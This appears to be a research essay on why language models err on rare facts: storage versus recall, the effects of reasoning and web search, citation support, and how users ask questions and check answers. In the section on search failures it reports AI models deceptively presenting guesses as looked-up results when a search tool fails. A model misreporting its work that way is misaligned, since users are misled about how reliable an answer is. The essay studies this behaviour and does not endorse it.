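Reading a fact once may change a model too little for it to recall the fact later. Suppose a model considers all 365 dates equally likely for a stranger's birthday, and reading one page triples the probability of the right date, from 0.3% to 0.8%. The model will still nearly always answer wrongly, and later training may erase this gain. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of existing models on documents with updated facts. The models learned little about subjects that had been rare in their original training text, and soon forgot it. They learned more about common subjects, but forgot much of that too.

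Models do learn some rare facts. The model that Gottesman and colleagues trained learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

Storage space is also limited. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small models on invented biographical facts and found that they stored at most 2.3 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Researchers usually round this to two. Picking one date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so a birthday needs roughly four parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 1.6 billion birthdays if it stored only the dates, without names or anything else.

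But that estimate is for facts the model saw 1,000 times each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which capacity also depended on the number of passes through the data. That study estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes. A model sees a fact from one obscure web page far fewer times, so it may fail to store the fact even when it has spare capacity.

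Larger models seem to need fewer exposures to learn something. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and controlled how often each appeared. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. This fits the idea behind Smith and colleagues' formula for references, that stored facts interfere with one another less in a larger model.

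Li tested the effect of model size with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but on these questions newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, as one would expect if size limits knowledge. However, Li set the levels by checking which of six increasingly capable models could answer each question, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This built some of the link between size and accuracy into the test. A model must also both store a fact and recall it to answer correctly, so accuracy alone cannot show which of the two failed.

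A common fact can also crowd out a rarer one that resembles it, an effect that *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) calls knowledge overshadowing. For example, in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who had recorded for Warner Bros. but had no association with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, perhaps because its training text links Clapton more strongly with Warner Bros.

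According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the hallucination rate R follows

R = α log(P/P₀),

where P is how many times more common the dominant fact is than the one it crowds out, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. If each tenfold increase in P added 10 percentage points, a rival 1,000 times as common would cause 20 points more errors than one 10 times as common. The rate also rose with the logarithm of model size, so a larger model may not solve this problem.

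Tong and colleagues tested the mechanism by inventing 50 pairs of people and further training three open models on facts about them. The more often a fact about one person appeared in the training data, the more it biased the model's later answers towards that person. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

Overshadowing fits both accounts. A common fact might prevent a model from learning a rare one, or the model might store both and produce the wrong one. The errors that Tong and colleagues studied are mainly of the second kind.

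### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test that measures storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test storage, they gave a model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In a second version, the passage ended with a question about the bassist. They did not let the model think before responding in either version, and counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of them.

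To test recall, Calderon and colleagues asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse questions asked which band Paterson had formed. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four correctly more than half the time. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, sampling eight responses to each question. The table shows results for five of the models, as shares of all facts.

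| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Stored but not known | Neither stored nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 18% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 9% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 0.5% | 13% | 85% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%, so most of their failures were in recall. GPT-5.2 had stored 92%, but recall failures still accounted for over 70% of the facts it did not know even with thinking.

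Calderon and colleagues conclude that greater size mainly improves storage, because recall failures rose from 13% of facts in the smallest Gemma model to 32% in the largest. But the largest model had also stored far more facts, so there were more it could fail to recall. Of the facts each model had stored, the share it could recall without thinking rose from 6% to 47%, so size also seems to help with recall.

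To compare rare facts with common ones, Calderon and colleagues took facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages and the most-viewed 20%. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Measure | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts known with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

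Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 60% of all the facts from rarely viewed pages. That share would have risen to 63% if the model had stored these facts as reliably as those from popular pages, and to 80% if it had instead recalled them as reliably. Thinking raised the share to about 79%. The model had not stored roughly a quarter of the facts it still could not recall.

The scoring makes recall look worse, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its stored facts under that rule, but 17% when only questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia text were counted. Much of the measured recall problem therefore comes from reverse questions, which go against that order. Reverse questions were no harder than the others when the models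 could choose from four options, so the models had evidently learned something about the link in both directions.

A model may also complete a passage without having stored the fact. The passages averaged 116 words, and a strong model might infer the missing name from clues in them. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select answers that were hard to guess. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so the clues alone are rarely enough for a weak model, but a stronger one could make better use of them.

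### Recognising what a model cannot produce

In the authorship study, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could recognise authors it had failed to name. For each paper, GPT-4o chose between the true author list and three false lists of the same length. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so they rescaled the scores to put guessing at 0% and perfect accuracy at 100%. On this scale, GPT-4o scored 79% for papers with at most two citations, although it had named almost none of their authors correctly when asked directly.

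That test was fairly easy because the false lists contained random people from the same broad field. A model could often pick the true list by matching researchers to topics, even if its training data didn't include the paper. In a harder version, each false list kept the true first author and replaced another name with one of that author's real collaborators. The score for the least cited papers fell to 53%.

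This is still well above guessing, but it does not show that GPT-4o had stored half of the author lists. It could have chosen correctly because the remaining authors often appear together on other papers. If the three false lists changed different names, the true list would also contain the names that appeared most often across the options, so GPT-4o could have picked it without any information about the paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures are mainly retrieval failures, but their evidence is weakest for rarely cited papers.

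They also looked for signs of familiarity in the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. A simple formula applied to a model's state just before it began to answer explained about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of a paper's citation count, compared with only 13% for the title alone. The models' internal activity evidently reflects how well known a paper is before they name anyone.

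Zhong and colleagues then altered this state while the models answered questions about 50 papers they usually got right. Pushing it away from the pattern typical of correct answers raised Qwen's error rate from 10% to 70%, compared with at most 48% for random changes of the same size. Pushing it toward that pattern did not help the models name authors they had previously got wrong. The internal signal could be used to determine when a model should abstain, but it can reflect a paper's obscurity even if the model has not stored who wrote it.

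Ye and colleagues have better evidence on exposure, from their name counts for OLMo 2. On subjects named exactly once, a simple classifier trained on the smallest model's internal activity scored 84%, while the model answered only 54% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing would score 25% on those questions but probably about 50% for the classifier, since such classifiers scored only 51% to 64% on events after the models' training. Adjusted for guessing, the scores would be about 68% and 39%. The gap is still large, though it narrowed in larger models, and it suggests that even a subject named once can leave a trace the model fails to use.

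### How thinking helps with recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models answer questions about a single fact, even though such questions have no steps to work through. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question from models whose thinking can be switched on and off. With thinking on, the models gave right answers that they seldom or never gave with it off, even in 100 attempts.

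Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the text says. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. The model had given 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but with the repeated phrase it gave the correct year, 2018.

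Recalling related facts also helps. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had listed, without the answer, and it still answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length did not have this effect.

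This method depends on the related facts being true. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when every fact the model had listed was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because the model makes more errors on harder questions, both in the facts it lists and in its answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. The method may therefore help less with obscure subjects, because the model has fewer reliable facts about them to build on.

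Training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not use thinking for recall as well as they could, and that training can teach them to use it better. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer without thinking, rewarding them only for right answers. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 24% to 31%.

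Most of the improvement came from answers the models could already produce occasionally. After training, a model answered correctly on the first try about 52% of the questions it had previously got right in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts, compared with 6% to 13% of those it had never got right. On SimpleQA, where accuracy started at 4% to 5%, training made no meaningful difference. The models may not have stored those facts, or they may have produced right answers too rarely for the training to reinforce them. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining, which encourages guessing.

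### Why longer reasoning can increase errors

Other research has found that longer reasoning can lead to more false answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5-mini's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA rose by more than 15% as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. GPT-5's rose by 9% and gpt-oss-20b's by 25%, while Grok-3 mini's fell by 4.4%. The increases came mainly from questions that the models had left unanswered when they reasoned less.

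Both findings can be true. Suppose a model with little thinking time answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. With more time, it answers 45 correctly and 35 wrongly, and abstains on 20. It recalls 5 more facts but states 15 more falsehoods. Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their grades and told models to reply with just an answer, so their results show how thinking affects recall but not how often it replaces an abstention with an error.

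The trade-off is probably worst for the most obscure facts. Li found that thinking helped most with moderately obscure questions and not at all with the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception at the second-hardest level, where thinking raised its accuracy from 16.5% to 46.4%. If a model has not stored a fact, more reasoning can rarely supply it but may still lead the model to answer. Ye and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models more confident in their answers about events after their training, but no better at judging whether those answers were right.

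### A test on genuinely obscure facts

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Developers also tend to favour it as training text, so even a rarely viewed page may get more exposure than a local archive or an uncited paper. Li's hardest questions cover rarer facts, including the work of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. The best models answered about 22% to 28% of these hardest questions correctly. Li chose them partly because a leading model had failed on them, so the scores do not estimate accuracy on obscure facts in general. But they do mean that one cannot assume the 95% to 98% storage rates on Wikipedia hold for the rarest facts.

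For a decisive test, researchers could take a model whose training text is public and pick obscure facts that appear in that text once, ten times or 100 times, from sources such as local records and little-cited papers. They would also need similar facts that never appear in it, to measure how often the model can complete a passage by guessing from context. For example, if the model completed 30% of the passages about facts it had seen once and 25% of those about facts it had never seen, it would have stored only about 7% of the once-seen facts it could not guess.

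The researchers would then ask the model about the same facts without the passages, with and without thinking, and let it abstain. If it completed many more seen passages than unseen ones but still failed the questions, the facts would be hard to reach, and better training or more thinking might recover them. If it completed both at nearly the same rate, the facts would be missing from the model, and more thinking would mostly produce more guesses.

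## Whether search removes the errors on rare facts

A model that can find a fact by searching the web may not need to have stored it. Gaps in its training then matter much less, and the link between rarity and error should fade as search becomes standard. Two earlier results support this. A simple program that looked up disease profiles did about as well on the rarest diseases as on less rare ones, and models that chose medical codes from search results almost stopped inventing codes.

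But those systems had an easier task than a model searching the open web. Each had a catalogue of all the diseases or codes it might need, whereas the web may have only one page about an obscure subject, or none.

### Where a search can go wrong

A model that uses its own confidence to decide when to search will skip some searches it needed, just as it fails to abstain on some wrong answers. But developers can have it search even when its confidence is fairly high, because a needless search only takes extra time, whereas a needless abstention loses a right answer.

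Even when a model can search, the riskiest subjects may be those it half knows. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about obscure items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the same questions about invented papers and artworks. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but struggled with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item often leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. A model that mistakes such a trace for knowledge may answer without searching.

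Next, the model has to find a source. The only document that states a rare fact may be behind a paywall or in a scanned file that search engines handle badly. If the search fails, the model should tell the user, but it may guess instead. OpenAI tested a similar situation by disabling a model's browsing tool or making it return errors. Its graders classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. An empty search differs from a broken tool, but in both cases a model can present a guess as something it looked up.

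A search may also return pages about the wrong subject. Most results for an obscure person, for example, may be about a famous namesake.

A model can find the right page and still misread it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) classifies the errors of legal agents, programs in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Its categories include ignoring an exception to a rule, distorting one of the rule's elements, and giving the wrong legal effect. Someone who checked only that the cited law existed would miss all of these errors.

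Finally, the model has to weigh the page against its memory. If it strongly associates a scientist with one university, it might still say the scientist earned a PhD there, even after reading a page that names a different one. It could also abandon a correct memory because of a mistaken page, and for an obscure subject there may be no second page to contradict the first. The model's own earlier answers can mislead it too. In the conversations Fan and colleagues studied, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

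### Why early retrieval could lower accuracy

In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects and could make answers about popular ones worse. A simple formula shows how both can happen. Let m be a model's accuracy from memory, q its accuracy when it uses a source, and s the share of questions for which it finds and uses one. If its memory is equally good on questions with and without a source, then

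accuracy with search = s × q + (1 − s) × m.

Search therefore changes accuracy by s × (q − m). It raises accuracy when the source is more reliable than the model's memory and lowers it when the source is less reliable.

Suppose an early system answers 85% of questions correctly when it uses a source. On obscure subjects, it answers 20% correctly from memory and finds a source for 70% of questions, so search raises its accuracy from 20% to 65.5%. On popular subjects, it answers 90% correctly from memory and finds a source for 95% of questions, so search lowers its accuracy from 90% to about 85%. This system would do best to search only for obscure subjects.

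Reading sources more accurately has removed much of the risk of error on popular subjects, but it doesn't help when sources are missing. Even if the same system read every source perfectly, it would answer only 76% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, because it would have to answer 30% of them from memory.

### The same models with search on and off

Search now removes most errors on short questions with a known answer. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly. With web search, it can reach 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. They estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty, so little room is left for improvement.

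This is strong evidence that a model with search doesn't have to remember a fact that is stated clearly somewhere on the web. It is much weaker evidence about facts that are hard to find, because test developers can only use questions whose answers they can confirm. The questions and answers are also public, so some searches may find the test itself.

Search also seems to help most where a model's memory is weakest. In OpenAI's tests of long answers, browsing cut gpt-5-thinking's error rate by about a third for broad concepts and by nearly three quarters for biographies. However, plenty of web pages describe the people in those biographies.

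Newer models may be making better use of search results. OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-5.2 that turning on search lowered the share of responses with errors by 31% for GPT-5.1 and by 49% for GPT-5.2.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes Google's FACTS benchmark, which also scores models both from memory and with search. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores does not isolate the effect of searching.

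### A harder test with citations

Fan and colleagues designed their main test to stay hard for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims in every answer.

In the first three subjects, a grading program extracts claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist, the citation gets the source's details wrong, or the source does not support the claim. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims for each model and subject. For programming,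 they measured the share of responses that installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models they tested with search both off and on.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, on | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
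| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2, but both models still had high rates. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Those two increases are small enough to be due to chance. Even if all the claims were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of about 3.4 points in either direction for GPT-5.2 and about 5 points for Opus.

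For GPT-5.2, reasoning made more difference than search on the legal questions. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at the default medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. All three rates with reasoning but without search were lower than the rate at the default setting with search. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier study of AI legal research tools or from bar exams. Many concern general rules, which a model may know well enough that search adds little. The full text of judgments may also be hard to reach without a paid database.

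These rates are far higher than OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing, which is 0.8% of claims on ChatGPT prompts. The questions here are harder, but the tests also differ. OpenAI's test measured whether claims were true, while this one measured whether the cited source supported them. A model that gives the right dose of a drug but cites a page that doesn't mention it passes the first test and fails the second. A model that accurately repeats a mistake from the page it cites fails the first and passes the second.

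The requirement to cite also makes the results without search understate the model's knowledge. Many people could correctly explain a medical guideline from memory but could not name a document that supports each sentence. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations rather than fewer false statements.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Many of the errors that remain after search are harder to notice. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model claimed that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real SimpleQA paper. The citation was correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who looked up the title would have found the paper and might not have checked the claim against it.

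For the research questions, the study reports separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. The total hallucination rate minus the share of claims with a wrong reference is the share of claims with a real source that did not support them.

| Outcome for each claim | GPT-5.2 Thinking, off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, on | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on |
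|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
| Real source, claim unsupported | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| Real source, claim supported | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

Search removed about four fifths of the missing or wrong references for both models. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims citing a real source that did not support them hardly changed, so these claims rose from 63% to 88% of its errors. For Opus, the share of such claims fell by half, which shows that search can reduce both kinds of error.

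Among GPT-5.2's claims with a real source, the share that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49% with search. For Opus, it fell from 74% to 24%. GPT-5.2's figure understates its improvement because search also raised the share of its claims with a real source from 72% to 94%, so more claims could fail in this way.

The models' choice of sources may explain part of the difference between them. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Opus cited many more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found, so a model might cite a paper after seeing only a short extract. Encyclopedic pages are easier to read but less likely to cover obscure findings. Opus's approach might therefore work less well when only a little-cited paper can answer a specialist's question.

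The grader's mistakes probably explain some, but not most, of the unsupported claims. Two graduate students independently annotated more than 120 claims from the research questions. The grader matched their agreed judgement on 97% of references and 88% of decisions about support, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The grader normally works from about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, so it can miss support elsewhere in a long paper. But even if it had wrongly failed 12% of all claims, about a third of GPT-5.2's claims would still have had a real source that did not support them.

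Citing a real source can also make an error harder to catch. Suppose a model without search gives 40 false answers, and the user catches half of them because the cited works do not exist. With search, the model gives 20 false answers, but each cites a real page and the user catches only two. Search has halved the number of errors, but the number of undetected errors has fallen only from 20 to 18.

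### Searching for every claim

A model that searches two or three times while writing a long answer will still take many details from memory. Critics of search as a solution argue that the model cannot look up every statement, and the details it leaves unchecked may include rare dates and figures that it mentions in passing.

The usual reply is that search is becoming cheap enough to check every claim. The grader that Fan and colleagues built runs up to five rounds of searches per claim and retrieves five results in each. Grading ten answers, with about 120 claims in total, cost about $0.11 in search queries, or roughly one cent per answer, plus the cost of the model that read the results. The two students took around ten hours to annotate a similar number of claims.

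At that price, the search queries are hardly an obstacle. The delay and the cost of reading the results are bigger obstacles, since checking an answer with 12 claims could return as many as 300 results. A developer could reduce both by checking only exact figures, quotations and claims about obscure subjects. But a checker as accurate as this grader would still pass some unsupported claims and reject some supported ones.

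Cheaper search also doesn't help with a fact that no accessible page states. Fan and colleagues expect more computing and more careful reading to reduce errors in detailed, cited claims, but they consider niche facts intrinsically difficult because new ones keep emerging. That seems too pessimistic about new facts that somebody has published clearly. A model that can search may be able to use a page from yesterday more easily than an old one in a paper archive. Facts with few accessible sources are likely to remain difficult, whatever their age.

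### What a paired test would measure

The evidence so far suggests that search removes most errors on rare facts when they are stated plainly on a page that search can find. When an answer has to draw details from specialist documents, search removes most invented sources but can leave many claims that the cited sources do not support. These results do not show how much of the gap between common and rare facts remains with search. HalluHard drew half of its research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but its main results combine the two groups. The questions are also about topics rather than named papers, so a model can answer a question based on an obscure paper by citing a famous one.

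A better test would give the same model the same questions with search off and on. Testers would sort the questions by how often each fact appears in an open model's training text, and separately by how many accessible web pages state it. These two counts can differ greatly. Most of the Nigerian statistics that strong models failed on came from a single survey report, so a model that found the report could answer most of those questions.

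A third run, in which the testers supply the right document, would show where the remaining errors come from. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions about rare facts wrong from memory, 15% wrong with search, and 5% wrong when given the document. About 10 of the remaining 15 percentage points would come from failing to search, find a source or identify the right subject, and the other 5 from misreading the document or answering from memory instead.

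The testers would record whether each answer was true. They would require citations only when search was on, and would record separately whether the cited page supported the answer. They would count both the answers that search corrected and those it made worse. If search corrected 30% of answers and made 5% worse, measuring the net gain of 25 points to within 5 points either way would take about 440 questions in each group (1.96² × (0.35 − 0.25²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 442).

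If search closed the gap for facts stated on many pages but not for facts stated on only one or two, the remaining problem would be access to sources, which libraries and archives could do as much to improve as AI developers. If the gap persisted even when models were given the right document, they would be misreading unfamiliar material or relying on what they learned in training instead, and only better models would help.

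## Whether people ask about rare facts and check the answers

The harm from errors that remain after search depends on users as well as models. In the formula from the first view, the error rate on rare facts matters more if people often ask about them and seldom notice false answers. Critics of average error rates usually assume that people do both. Companies have published a great deal about what people ask chatbots, but there is little evidence on how often people ask about rare facts, or check the answers, compared with common ones.

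### What people ask

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and 24% of that is about 600 million requests for information. If one in 20 of those concerned a rare fact, that would be 30 million such questions a day.

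The true share of questions about rare facts could be much higher or lower, because the categories group questions by topic rather than by how rare the fact is. The most common of the 24 detailed topics was specific information, such as facts about people and places. That topic would include both a question about a president's birthday and one about a village schoolteacher's.

People can also receive rare facts without asking for them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as asking, 11% as expressing, and 40% as doing, in which the user wants a finished piece of work. A request for a draft legal letter counts as doing, but the letter may cite an obscure regulation the user has never heard of. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it.

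*Signals individual data*, which OpenAI updated in October 2026, covers messages up to September and breaks them down by topic, purpose, region and type of user, but not by how rare the facts involved are. It leaves out accounts that organisations manage, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Many specialist questions may come from those accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that people use Claude for relatively high-skill tasks, and that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. But a high-skill task may not depend on rare facts, as when a programmer solves a hard problem with well-documented tools.

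Outsiders can't re-sort the companies' data. A study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), points out that the aggregate reports don't let readers look inside their categories. Researchers could re-sort donated conversations by how often each subject appears in an open collection of training text.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,919 people, places and other named things from real chatbot conversations and asked 15 models to write about each one. Half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, which is good evidence that people ask about subjects missing from tests built on Wikipedia. The models consistently hallucinated more about the subjects without a page.

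However, half of the subjects can account for far fewer than half of the questions. If people asked about five celebrities 19 times each and five obscure people once each, only 5% of the questions would concern the obscure people. A missing Wikipedia page is also a rough proxy for rarity, because a new product or a minor online celebrity can appear on thousands of web pages without having a Wikipedia article.

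### Need and convenience

One reason to think people need help most with rare facts is that they ask about what they don't know. Most adults know the capital of France, so they have no reason to ask. If people asked only when they lacked an answer, rare facts would make up a larger share of their questions than of the facts they use.

But people also ask because it is quick. Chatterji and colleagues describe information seeking as a very close substitute for web search, and people have long used search engines to confirm things they half remember. Asking about facts they already know can greatly reduce the share of their questions that are about rare facts. Suppose a person needs 10,000 facts in a year, of which 100 are rare, and already knows 95% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones. If they ask only about the facts they don't know, they ask about 495 common facts and 80 rare ones,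 so 14% of their questions are about rare facts. If they also ask about a tenth of the facts they already know, the share drops to about 5%.

A fact can be new to the person asking about it and still be common in training text. A schoolchild may know nothing about photosynthesis, for example, though millions of pages explain it. Much of what people need to know is like this, and models answer such questions well.

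It is hard to infer need from usage in health. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, and people send between 1.5 and 2 million questions about health insurance each week, according to HLTH (2026). The terms of one insurer's plan may appear in very few documents. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, which OpenAI presents as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when they can't see a doctor. But a clinic that opens for 50 hours a week is closed for 70% of the week, so conversations spread evenly over day and night would give the same figure. People sleep for part of that time, so the figure does suggest some extra use when clinics are closed, but less than "seven in ten" implies.

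People may rely on language models more as they gain experience with them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed users' histories and found that they started with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to more sensitive and high-stakes topics, including physical and mental health. The study suggests that this wider range of topics may reflect growing trust. If that is right, people ask higher-stakes questions as they become less inclined to doubt the answers.

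### Whether people notice a false answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three models' confidence in their own answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. With ordinary explanations, people's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models', and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The explanations left out some of the information about reliability that was present in the models' confidence.

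The researchers then varied the wording of the explanations and, for each answer, chose one that matched the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change. For the gap in telling right answers from wrong ones, it was above 100 in two comparisons and 6.5 in the third.

This supports the proposal by Yona and colleagues that models should hedge when they are unsure. But a reader who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right may still use it without checking it.

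Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. In about one in eight, Claude produced a finished item such as a document, an app or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations than in the others, but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points). With samples this large, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 3 points.

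The gap is harder to interpret. Anthropic could see only what users typed into the chat, so someone who opened a library catalogue in another window would appear not to have checked. Users can also test code by running it. Factual precision may matter less for some finished items, such as the layout of an app. The finding is worrying mainly for documents full of factual claims, which Anthropic does not report separately.

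Asking a language model whether a citation is valid is an unreliable way to check it. *GhostCite* (2026) tested this and found that models were right 38% of the time on average, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Programs that look references up, such as the grader in *HalluHard*, do far better.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known court case involving AI hallucinations, the lawyers' brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. They had used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The lack of access that leads someone to ask a chatbot can also make its answer hard to check.

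In other cases, a false answer is obvious to one person, but few others would have reason to doubt it. Nature (2026) describes a citation to a paper that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, had supposedly published in *Nature*. Cabanac recognised that the title resembled that of a 2021 preprint that had never appeared in any journal.

### Invented references in published research

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of errors that nobody caught, audited 111 million scientific references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. The researchers searched for each title in an index built from two academic databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were unlikely to be academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that their software had extracted badly. These steps left 1.54% unmatched.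 They searched for these on Google Scholar and counted a reference as valid if it appeared there or if several papers had cited the same title.

A real reference can go unmatched because of a formatting error or an obscure source, and a small, fairly stable share of references already did so before ChatGPT. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated that share as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to language models. This avoids counting ordinary mistakes as hallucinations, though it can't identify which references are invented. The table gives their estimates for August 2025 and compares the last authors on papers that cited invented works with those on similar papers.

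| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all references | Number that month | Last author's earlier papers, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

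If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random tenth of the papers. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only references whose titles don't exist. The count leaves out real titles with invented authors and real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

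Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. This suggests that the errors come from authors accepting some of a model's suggestions without looking them up, rather than from a few people submitting entirely fabricated papers. It also makes the errors harder for reviewers to find, because two or three references picked at random would usually all be real.

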